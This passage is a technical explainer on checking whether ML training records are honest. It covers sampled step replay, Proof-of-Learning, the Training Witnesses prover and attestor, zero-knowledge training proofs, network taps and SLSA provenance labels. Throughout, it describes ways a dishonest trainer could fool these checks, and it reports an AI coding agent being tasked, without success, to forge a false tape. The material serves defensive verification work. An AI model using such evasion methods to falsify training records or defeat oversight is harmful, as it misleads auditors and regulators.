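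Atlas and SLSA's draft both exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which someone extracts secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a history of side-channel vulnerabilities in both SGX and TDX as one reason they built AIBoMGen without trusted hardware. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when a lab rents its machines, because the lab has no physical access to them. It is a serious omission when a lab that the reader distrusts trains on its own cluster, because the lab can tamper with the machines for as long as it likes.

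## Can a training record be checked without trusting the trainer?

A training record can be partly checked without trusting the trainer, who may be one researcher or a whole lab. The trainer publishes digests of the weights and data during the run. Instead of trusting the process that wrote the record, a verifier reruns some of the training steps, or checks a mathematical proof of them, to test whether the declared training step leads from one published state to the next. The lowest-overhead system that does this for language models still relies on a program running on the trainer's machine.

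### Replaying a sample of steps

A training step takes the current weights, the optimizer's state and a batch of data, and produces updated weights and state. If the trainer has saved a step's inputs and outputs, someone else can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

Before any checking starts, the trainer must commit to the run by publishing a digest of each state and each batch. Otherwise the trainer could wait to hear which steps the verifier wants and prepare only those. The verifier must then choose the steps at random.

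Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, and k steps are false. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1 percent, the chance of finding at least one of the 200 undeclared steps in the 20,000-step example is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only one step were false, the chance of finding it would be 1 percent.

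| False steps | Chance of detection, p = 1% | Chance of detection, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

To check 1 percent of the 20,000 steps, the verifier replays about 200. That takes about five hours on the same 32 GPUs at the speed assumed earlier for the 20-day run, plus the time to load the saved states.

The formula accounts for the number of false steps but not for how much each one matters. If the researcher spread the 819,200 undeclared sequences evenly over the run, all 20,000 steps would be false, and the verifier would almost certainly find one. If the researcher instead replaced the weights in a single step with finished weights from elsewhere, only that step would be false, and the verifier would miss it 99 times in 100. A verifier could reduce this risk by always replaying the steps in which the weights changed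 most.

Saving the states takes a lot of storage. A 7-billion-parameter model's weights take up 14 gigabytes per copy, so saving them after each of 20,000 steps would fill 280 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. Saving every hundredth state cuts this to 2.8 terabytes, but the verifier may then have to replay up to 100 steps to check one.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues published an early scheme of this kind, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run, and a verifier replays the training between some of them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider it impractical at scale because the trainer has to save chunks of the parameter updates frequently. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, say it has low overhead but describe its guarantee as statistical, not cryptographic.

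A dishonest trainer could game the scheme by leaving out part of the run (partial logging) or showing only the checkpoints that look right (cherry-picking), as Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) later noted in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Both attacks work only if the trainer can decide afterwards what the verifier sees, so Akgül and colleagues want the trainer to commit to the data and the sequence of states in advance.

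Committing in advance doesn't stop a trainer from inventing the whole sequence. Someone with copied weights could try to construct checkpoints that lead from a random start to those weights, then commit to the checkpoints. If the verifier accepts small numerical differences, each invented step only has to fall within that tolerance. The scheme protects against this only if constructing such a sequence takes about as much computation as training the model.

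### Why an honest replay may not match

Verifiers would prefer to accept no differences, but GPUs can give slightly different results for the same step. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

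A GPU adds up numbers from many threads, and the order can depend on which thread finishes first. The order can also vary when several GPUs combine their gradients. Because of rounding, a different order can change the result slightly. Any difference changes the digest, so an honest trainer could fail a check that compares digests.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose forcing the GPUs to use fixed algorithms, so that every replay matches bit for bit. They put the added time at 1.6 to 8.2 percent of training time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, mostly in one part of the attention calculation. On the 20-day run, 8.2 percent would be about 40 hours.

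The overhead is much higher when several GPUs share each layer, as in the earlier Megatron-LM example. The GPUs must then combine large partial results at every layer, and NVIDIA's fast method for this isn't deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. The deterministic settings reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné and colleagues suggest writing a custom routine for this case.

Verification is also harder on different hardware, because two kinds of GPU may round differently even with fixed algorithms. Replaying the training on the trainer's own GPUs avoids this, but then somebody has to make sure the trainer doesn't interfere with the replay.

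### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma's system replays steps on the trainer's GPUs while the run is still going on. A program called the prover runs beside the training script and writes a "tape", a chain of signed records with one record per step. The tape starts with a single-use random number, a digest of the initial state and a digest of the declared update function, the compiled program that carries out one training step. For each step, the prover does the following:

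1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch before the update.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It computes a pseudo-random number from these records and the previous ones. The number determines whether to replay the step, and in the tests this happened for 1 percent of steps.
4. If the step is selected, the prover runs the declared update function again from the earlier state. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
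5. It signs the record together with a digest of the previous record, using a key that it never uses again.

The verifier checks that the signatures are valid, that each step starts from the state in which the last one ended, that the prover sampled steps by the rule, and that the published weights match the tape. It does this without replaying any steps. It can process the tape as a stream, so its memory use stays constant however long the run is.

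The system also measures the size of the update function. Otherwise a researcher could hide a whole dataset inside the function, and the data fingerprints would be accurate but useless.

#### Fingerprints of the data

For each batch, the prover computes a secure digest of the whole batch and a quick hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, which is 32 in Liu and Sharma's example code. Someone with a copy of a benchmark's test questions can compute the same quick hashes for them and look for matches on the tape.

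If the 200 undeclared steps appeared on the tape with their real data, this search could find them. If the researcher recorded the declared data instead, a replay would use that data and produce different weights. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase of a test question.

#### The sketch of the weights

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the prover first compresses them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Almost any change to the weights changes the sketch, but because the sketch is smaller, some changes cancel out and leave it the same.

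Liu and Sharma prove that such a hidden change can't be confined to a few weights. If the narrow matrix has l columns, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it affects. A replay also compares one weight chosen at random, so the more weights the researcher changes, the likelier it is that the replay finds one. If a hidden change alters at least G of the model's N weights, the chance of catching that step is at least

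p × G / N.

This is smaller than p, so the simple formula above overstates the chance of catching an attacker who can hide from the sketch. Suppose, for illustration, that each row has 4,096 weights and the narrow matrix has 41 columns. A hidden change could then alter 42 weights in every row, about 1 percent of the model. With p at 1 percent, the guaranteed chance of catching one such step is about 0.01 percent, and over 200 steps it is about 2 percent instead of 87 percent. A change to one row would have an even weaker guarantee.

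These are worst cases, and a useful attack would be hard to build. Once the researcher has chosen 42 consecutive positions, keeping the sketch the same fixes the proportions of the changes, so the researcher can choose only their overall size. Training on undeclared text and then removing the part of the change that shows up in the sketch would be easier, but this would alter nearly every weight, so comparing a single weight would usually catch it.

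#### Tests and costs

Liu and Sharma also attacked the sketch directly on a 100-million-parameter model, trying to change the model's answers on chosen text without disturbing the sketch or the model's behaviour on its training text. The sketch detected every attack shown in their plots, and the attacks that came closest to evading it barely changed the answers. Their security proof assumes exact arithmetic, so these tests are the only evidence for how the sketch behaves with floating-point rounding.

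In tests that replaced, added or removed sequences in the data, the system detected nearly all attacks large enough to poison a model. The tests spread these changes uniformly over the run, which makes many steps false. An attacker who concentrated the same changes in a few steps would have a better chance of avoiding detection.

The performance tests covered models from 100 million to about 2 billion parameters on one or two GPUs. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A 1.19 ratio would add almost four days to the 20-day run if it held on 32 GPUs, which Liu and Sharma didn't test. They report that the system does best when GPUs spend much of their time communicating, so the slowdown may be larger for jobs that communicate less.

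A researcher could also restart the run until the prover happened to sample no false steps. To prevent this, the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma say that cheating by repetition would take about 100 full runs at a sampling rate of 1 percent, but this doesn't follow from the formula. A run with 200 false steps goes undetected about 13 percent of the time, so cheating would take seven or eight attempts on average. The registration rule is therefore important, especially for short fine-tuning jobs that a researcher has the resources to repeat.

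### The attestor on the trainer's machine

All of this depends on the prover being honest, but the trainer controls the process the prover runs in. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can change the script, data, memory and storage. To protect the prover, they add an attestor, an obfuscated program that measures the rest of the system and holds the signing secrets. They assume the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code or modify it without making the tape invalid.

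If that assumption fails, the sampling rate no longer matters. The researcher could train on undeclared data for 200 steps, write a tape that lists only the declared data, and record every replay as successful. The verifier would have no replay of its own to compare with the tape.

The assumption is hard to justify if the attacker is determined. The attestor runs on a machine where the trainer can read memory and repeat an experiment as often as necessary. Unlike an SGX enclave, the attestor has no processor feature protecting it from other programs. Liu and Sharma grant the attacker only a user's level of control, but a lab that trains on its own cluster also controls the operating system. Obfuscation makes the signing secrets harder to find, but they are still inside the build environment, which violates SLSA's Level 3 rule.

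Part of the prover also shares a Python interpreter with the researcher's code. The system protects six kinds of Python state, for example by hashing the prover's functions and rechecking them at each call. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort.

Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid but false tape. The agent failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence because it covers one agent working from one set of instructions, and Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they didn't do a full professional audit. The attestor also relies on a long-lived root key, so someone who extracted that key might be able to forge tapes for other runs too.

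Liu and Sharma assume a stronger arrangement in their formal proofs, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program gave the stated result. The verifier can check the proof without trusting the machine, so the program doesn't need to be secret.

Replacing the attestor with a zkVM would require other changes. The current system chooses which steps to check at random, using a secret inside the attestor. A zkVM can hide secrets from the verifier but not from the person who runs it, so a trainer running one could work out in advance which false steps would go unchecked. The verifier would therefore have to make the random choice after each commitment.

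The proof would also have to cover the replay. If it covered only the hashing and signing, the trainer could supply an invented replay result, and the zkVM would correctly prove that it had hashed that result. The measured overheads come from the version with the obfuscated attestor, and proving even one replayed step takes far more compute than running it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

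A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. To prove a training step, the trainer writes it as a large set of equations, commits to all the values in them, and answers random challenges that false values would almost certainly fail. The verifier can check the result in seconds or less. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing protocols prove the entire run, from the training data and a random seed to the final model. Such a proof would rule out the undeclared steps and the copied weights.

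*zkDL* (2023) claims the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma cite a proving time of under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Other systems are much slower, according to figures collected by Xia and colleagues and by Liang, Guo and colleagues in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Kaizen and ZKAudit prove full training steps for small image models. VeriLoRA and a system by Akgül and colleagues prove steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

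| System | Proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |

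The systems use different hardware and settings, so the times are only a rough guide. Proving a step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on a 13-billion-parameter model with inputs of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. At that rate, proving 20,000 steps would take about 76 days.

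*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only randomly chosen parts of training. Proving 1 percent of the LoRA steps would take about 18 hours, with the same 87 percent chance of catching 200 false steps.

Even sampling doesn't make proofs practical when all the weights of a large model are trained. Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate that current methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, on the hardware of the 20-day run, a full proof would take more than 27,000 years and a 1 percent sample more than 270.

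Xia and colleagues explain why proofs are so slow. GPUs are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs use exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, including the gradients. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the step fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

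Exact arithmetic avoids the rounding problem, but the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one an ordinary GPU run performs. Akgül and colleagues replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones and approximate some functions. In their tests, these changes raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3 percent.

A proof also identifies a dataset only by its digest, as Laminator does, so somebody still has to examine the files.

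#### Proving the result instead of the run

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. Because the auditor chooses last, the trainer can't tune the weights to the test. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the training run, and verification takes less than half a second.

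The reported times are totals of separately measured operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. The method also gives no information about the training history. The model with 200 undeclared steps and a model copied from another lab would both pass if they did well enough on the test. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

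### An observer on the network

Peigné and colleagues propose a way to prove steps of full-scale training without the usual computational overhead. During the run, the trainer publishes digests of selected intermediate results in each layer. If an auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it on GPUs and gives the results to a zkVM, which checks them against the published digests and then tests random samples of the arithmetic. The zkVM uses the GPU's own number formats and never repeats the whole calculation.

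Digests that come only from the trainer could all describe a run that never happened. The auditor would therefore install a network tap, a device that copies the traffic between nodes, and the challenged step would have to reproduce the messages the tap recorded. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses network taps as its default source of evidence. It proposes checking samples of the recorded work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

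In the example job, a tap would record the gradients that the four nodes exchange, but not the traffic among the eight GPUs inside each node. The design also relies on training being deterministic, so that a replay produces the same messages.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the increase comes from making the computation deterministic. The trainer would also store the weights from the last 100 steps, about 81 terabytes. They haven't built the system, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems, the main one being how to match the data in network messages to the values in the calculation. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning after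 the main training run.

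## What is metadata written by the job still good for?

Metadata that a training job writes about itself is still useful for debugging, reproducing a run and holding someone to a claim. It can't support a decision that a dishonest researcher would want to influence, unless someone outside the job has checked it. Even SLSA's highest level allows some information to come from tenants.

### Fields that SLSA lets a tenant write

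At Level 1, a launcher or training script could write the whole provenance record. DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM don't save the required digest of the weights, so a lab would need a short script that hashes the finished file and records the hash with the commit, configuration and step count.

SLSA recommends that provenance contain the same information at every level, although Level 1 records may omit a few fields that are impractical to produce, which might include the digest of a 5-terabyte dataset. If the fields are the same, a lab can write its expectations and test its verifier on Level 1 records before it builds a protected control plane. Checks on these records would catch a researcher who accidentally trained from an experimental branch, but not one who entered a false commit in the record.

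From SLSA Level 2, the control plane must generate the provenance, except that tenants may write the names and digests of the outputs and any field that SLSA doesn't mark as required. The required fields are the build type, the external parameters and the platform's identity. A Level 2 platform may therefore let the job list its own dependencies and, on a literal reading, write its own start and finish times. Anyone who uses the running time to rule out a ten-minute copying job needs to know whether the job recorded those times. SLSA recommends but doesn't require that platforms document which fields tenants write, and it suggests doing so on the page that the platform's identifier links to.

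The wording for Level 3 is less clear. Its rule against tenant-written fields refers to both Level 2 exceptions, while SLSA's threat analysis mentions only the output digest. It would be safer for the platform to generate or verify every field except the output digest.

### Does the output-digest exception hold for weights?

SLSA's threat analysis includes an entry called "Forge output digest", in which a build reports a digest it never produced. The entry describes this as not a problem, so it offers no mitigation. In its example, a legitimate package has the digest abcdef and comes from the repository good/my-package. An attacker runs a build from evil/my-package and claims that it produced abcdef. Consumers who expect good/my-package reject the attacker's provenance because it names the wrong repository, so the false digest gains the attacker nothing. The attacker could also have made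 the claim true by having the build copy the legitimate package to its output.

The opposite case matters more for training. An approved job reports the digest of weights it didn't train, and the provenance attributes those weights to the approved parameters. SLSA's argument still applies, because a job that can report a false digest can usually also load finished weights and save them as its output. Computing the digest outside the job wouldn't stop the attack.

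A platform that relies on storage logs should hash the file it collects instead of trusting the digest the job reports, because this makes the attack easier to detect. A job can report a false digest by writing only 64 characters, but to copy the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, it has to read a 14-gigabyte file, and the storage log may show that. Hashing the file takes about seven seconds at 2 gigabytes per second.

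A footnote in SLSA points out that copying requires the attacker to have the artifact, because nobody can construct a file from its digest, and reports no known case where this causes trouble. Model weights might be such a case, because a lab can keep them private while their digest appears in a signed manifest. A researcher elsewhere could then obtain provenance for a model they have never possessed. The exception is safe for consumers who know where the model should come from, because they would reject that provenance, but an auditor trying to find out which lab trained the model would have two conflicting records.

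### Six classes of training claim

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks a model before a team uses it for training, fine-tuning or deployment, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. The gate's evidence includes training claims in six classes. Each claim is an attestation in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain.

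| Class of claim | Who could vouch for it | What the tenant's word adds | Platform record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: datasets, versions, digests, sampling policy | Storage service, for files it served; publisher, for their contents | Which files the workers used, and in what proportions | Log of files the job read |
| Code: scripts, configuration, commits | Control plane, for the commit it fetched | Settings the script changed while running | Submitted commit and command |
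| Environment: package lists, container image, library versions | Control plane, for the image it started | Packages the job installed later | Image digest; log of downloads |
| Hyperparameters: optimizer, learning rates, batch size, random seeds | Control plane, only for values in the submission | Values the workers used | Command line; digest of the configuration file |
| Compute context: accelerator type, driver and toolchain versions | Scheduler and administrators, for hardware and drivers | Software versions inside the container | Allocation of nodes and GPUs |
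| Run metadata: times, checksum of logs, output digests | Control plane, for times and files | What the log entries mean, and why the job restarted | Its own times, exit status and digests |

Each class contains some facts that the platform can record and others that only the job can record. In the data class, for example, the storage service can hash the files it serves, but the sampling policy, which determines how often each source appears in training, takes effect inside the workers.

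Compute context is the easiest class to contradict. If the tenant's statement lists H100 GPUs and the scheduler allocated an older type, the platform can tell that the statement is wrong, because the researcher doesn't control the scheduler's record. Hyperparameters are the hardest, since the platform knows only the values the researcher submitted. Tan and colleagues also suggest storing the hyperparameters and compute context as hashes to keep them confidential, but a platform that has only the hash of a batch size can't compare the value with the command line. A hash alone doesn't hide a batch size well, because anyone can hash the few plausible values and look for a match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, and the lab can later reveal the number to an auditor.

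If the storage log contains a dataset that the tenant left out of the metadata, the researcher has to explain the omission, even though the job may have opened the files without training on them. Agreement between the log and the metadata is weaker evidence than a contradiction, because the log doesn't cover downloads or what the workers did with the files.

Tan and colleagues haven't yet measured how well the gate in their position paper works. In their walkthrough, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing. This would work well against careless suppliers, but a supplier who signs a complete set of false training claims would pass the signature check. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed provenance is reliable, and they add file scanning and deployment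 limits. Those measures would help against malicious code but wouldn't reveal a false list of datasets.

### Uses for the tenant's record

#### Debugging and reproduction

For debugging, the job's own record is often the only useful one, since the platform has no access to loss values and can't tell which worker failed first. The reader is usually the person who ran the job, who has little reason to falsify the record. SLSA's provenance format has a byproducts field for such material. SLSA suggests using it for logs and for a digest of the configuration after the software has filled in all the values. The digest would help with the DeepSpeed configuration whose batch size was "auto".

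Metadata written by the job is still useful for repeating a run, which requires the learning rates, seeds and library versions. Only the tenant can supply most of these. Repeating the run can also expose errors in the record. If the declared batch size is 8 but the real one was 4,096, the second model will probably train very differently and somebody will look for the mistake. Small errors may go unnoticed, because two runs with the same settings also differ slightly.

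#### Incident investigation

Vandendriessche and colleagues mention a Stanford University investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset. A lab that had saved a list of datasets with each model could search those lists for LAION-5B and quickly find models to withdraw. The search would miss any model whose researcher forgot to list the dataset or used part of it under another name. The lab could therefore use the lists to identify affected models, but not to show that the others are unaffected.

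#### A claim that someone must answer for

A signed claim gives investigators someone to question, which works best if that person signed it themselves. When the job signs automatically, the researcher may never have read the statement. A lab could instead require the researcher to read a short summary after the run and sign it with a key kept outside the cluster, for example on a hardware token. A malicious package in the job could still put false values into the summary, but it couldn't sign for the researcher.

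Outsiders who distrust the whole lab need some other reason to believe that lying would harm it. SLSA lists legal and reputational incentives as one possible basis for trusting a producer, and describes the decision to trust one as a judgement with no straightforward answer.

#### A commitment made before the outcome

Tenants can also commit to a claim before they know which version of it will suit them. Suppose that, before starting a job, a researcher publishes the digest of a document that lists the datasets, the random seed and the planned 20,000 steps. Months later, somebody discovers that the model has memorised questions from a benchmark. The researcher can't substitute a document with a more convenient list, because its digest wouldn't match, though the original list may still be false.

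Values that don't exist at the start, such as the loss at step 5,000, have to leave the job while it runs. Liu and Sharma's software streams its record directly to the verifier and never stores it on the training machine, mainly because the record is large. A lab could stream ordinary metadata the same way, without replaying any steps. The job could still send false values, but it couldn't revise them after seeing how the run ended.

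A researcher could defeat this by publishing ten commitments with ten different lists and revealing only the best one. To prevent that, the platform could accept one commitment per job and include its digest among the external parameters.

### One run, two statements

Readers need to know which fields the platform recorded for itself. Three labels are enough:

- **Observed** means that the platform took the value from its own work, without asking the job.
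- **Declared** means that the researcher or the job supplied the value and nobody outside has checked it.
- **Verified** means that someone the tenant doesn't control has checked a declared value against independent evidence.

Google's k8s-aibom, introduced in *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026), already uses similar labels. It watches a Kubernetes cluster and writes inventories of the AI software on it, including distributed training jobs. It labels a value "declared" if the workload's configuration states it, "inferred" if the tool worked it out from evidence such as image names, and "unresolved" if it can't establish the details. The tenant chooses the image name, the environment variables and the command line, so it can falsify both declared and inferred values. Messenger's claim that the tool's labeling gives auditors "an unassailable chain of trust" therefore goes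 too far. The job can't change a record later, though, because the tool writes each one once, under its own service account.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a preprint about AI agents that do engineering work, uses the same three labels and adds "verified". Putting a declared value into a standard format doesn't change its label. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe ALOHA, a tool that builds standard inventories for Hugging Face models from the metadata their owners uploaded. ALOHA doesn't observe the training, so it can't detect a substituted model or an unreported step.

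Job 4172, from the first example of provenance, trains a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 days on four nodes, starting from commit a93f. A recording service outside the job signs the first statement in SLSA's format, and the researcher signs the second. Both contain the digest of the same weights file.

| Signer | Field | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | subject | model.safetensors, digest 7b1e… | Observed |
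| Platform | externalParameters | Repository, main branch, large.yaml, four nodes, digest of the researcher's commitment | Observed, as a request |
| Platform | internalParameters | Node names, GPU driver version | Observed |
| Platform | resolvedDependencies | Commit a93f, image digest, digests of files the job read from storage | Observed, possibly incomplete |
| Platform | builder.id | The lab's recording service | Observed |
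| Platform | metadata | Job 4172, start and finish times | Observed |
| Platform | byproducts | Digest of the job's metadata folder | Digest observed, contents declared |
| Researcher | Dataset digests | Digests of the declared files | Verified, if they match the storage service's digests |
| Researcher | Datasets used and their proportions | Declared list only | Declared |
| Researcher | Iteration and samples consumed | 20,000 and 81,920,000 | Declared |
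| Researcher | Learning rates and seeds | Values from the saved arguments | Declared |
| Researcher | Packages installed after the start | A list | Declared |
| Researcher | Number of parameters | 7 billion | Verified, by counting them in the weights file |

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, even though the control plane records them. The platform can attest that the researcher requested large.yaml, but the verifier must decide whether large.yaml is acceptable. The platform sets internal parameters itself, and SLSA doesn't require verifying them because consumers already trust the platform.

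The byproducts row links the two statements. The platform hashes the metadata folder when the job ends, so if the researcher changes the step count later, the hash won't match. The platform confirms only that the job left those files behind.

If 200 of the steps used a second dataset, the researcher's statement would be wrong only about the datasets and their proportions, and the platform's statement would still be accurate. If the job read the second dataset from the lab's storage, the dataset's digest would also appear among the resolved dependencies in the platform's statement, so comparing the two statements would reveal the omission.

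SLSA lets the platform add extra fields if their names begin with the vendor's name. Putting the step count in one of these fields would cause the same problem as having a signing service copy the count from a checkpoint.

A third signer can verify fields that the job only declared. An auditor who replays 1 percent of the steps, for example, can sign a statement naming the policy, the evidence and the result. SLSA's verification summary format lets a lab publish the result while keeping the details of its training private. The format is mainly for reporting SLSA levels but permits custom values. The summary should give the sampling rate, so that readers can work out how likely the replay was to miss false steps. According to the SLSA specification, a summary gives no protection if the verifier is compromised.

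### Decisions that can rest on declared fields

Koch proposes a rule for deciding what a piece of evidence may establish. Somebody other than the source writes a profile that lists the properties the source can vouch for. If an item of evidence e claims certain properties, a reader counts only

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e)),

which means the properties that the item claims and that its source's profile also allows. A claim passes if the trusted properties cover everything it requires and no other evidence contradicts it. Koch has tested the rule only in reference software, and for engineering tasks, but it can be applied to training records too.

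The claim that a model trained only on approved data requires three properties: the job read only approved files from storage, no data could arrive by another route, and the workers used the data as stated. A platform with a storage log and no network access for the job can establish the first two. The researcher's statement may cover all three. If the researcher is honest but fallible, the profile can let that statement establish the third property, and the claim passes. If the researcher may be hostile, the profile doesn't let the statement establish any of them, and the claim fails until somebody replays steps or supplies a proof.

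| Decision | Tenant honest but fallible | Tenant possibly hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a failed run | Yes | Yes, for leads to check against the scheduler's logs |
| Choose settings for a repeat run | Yes, after checking units such as batch size | Only if a failed repeat would cost little |
| Find models that used a bad dataset | Yes, with storage logs to catch omissions | Yes, to add models to the list but not to clear any |
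| Release a model as trained on approved data | Yes, if the platform's record agrees | No |
| Accept that a run stayed under a compute limit | Yes, after recalculating the total | No |
| Hold the signer to a false claim | Yes, as carelessness | Yes, as possible evidence of deceit |

When nobody has falsified the metadata, it is mainly useful for catching mistakes, and simple arithmetic catches many of them. For example, dividing 81,920,000 samples by 20,000 steps gives 4,096 samples per step, which should match the batch size in the configuration. If a run resumed with an incomplete counter, the result would be different. These checks are worth running on every model because they take almost no effort.

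In the hostile case, the platform can sometimes replace a declared value with its own upper bound. For the compute decision, it knows that 32 GPUs ran for 1.75 × 10⁶ seconds. If each GPU can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, the job used at most 5.6 × 10²² operations. That bound is twice the declared total of 2.8 × 10²², and it settles the decision only if the compute threshold is above 5.6 × 10²². It also excludes any compute that earlier jobs used to produce the starting checkpoint.

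A hostile tenant's statement can still count against the tenant. If it lists an unreviewed dataset, a verifier has good reason to reject the model. But if the verifier rejects only on such an admission, the tenant can avoid rejection by leaving the field out, so the verifier should also reject statements that lack the field. SLSA similarly advises that deleting an extra field shouldn't turn a rejection into an acceptance.

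Trusting the tenant also means trusting every library the workers load, because a malicious package can change the declared values even if the researcher is honest.
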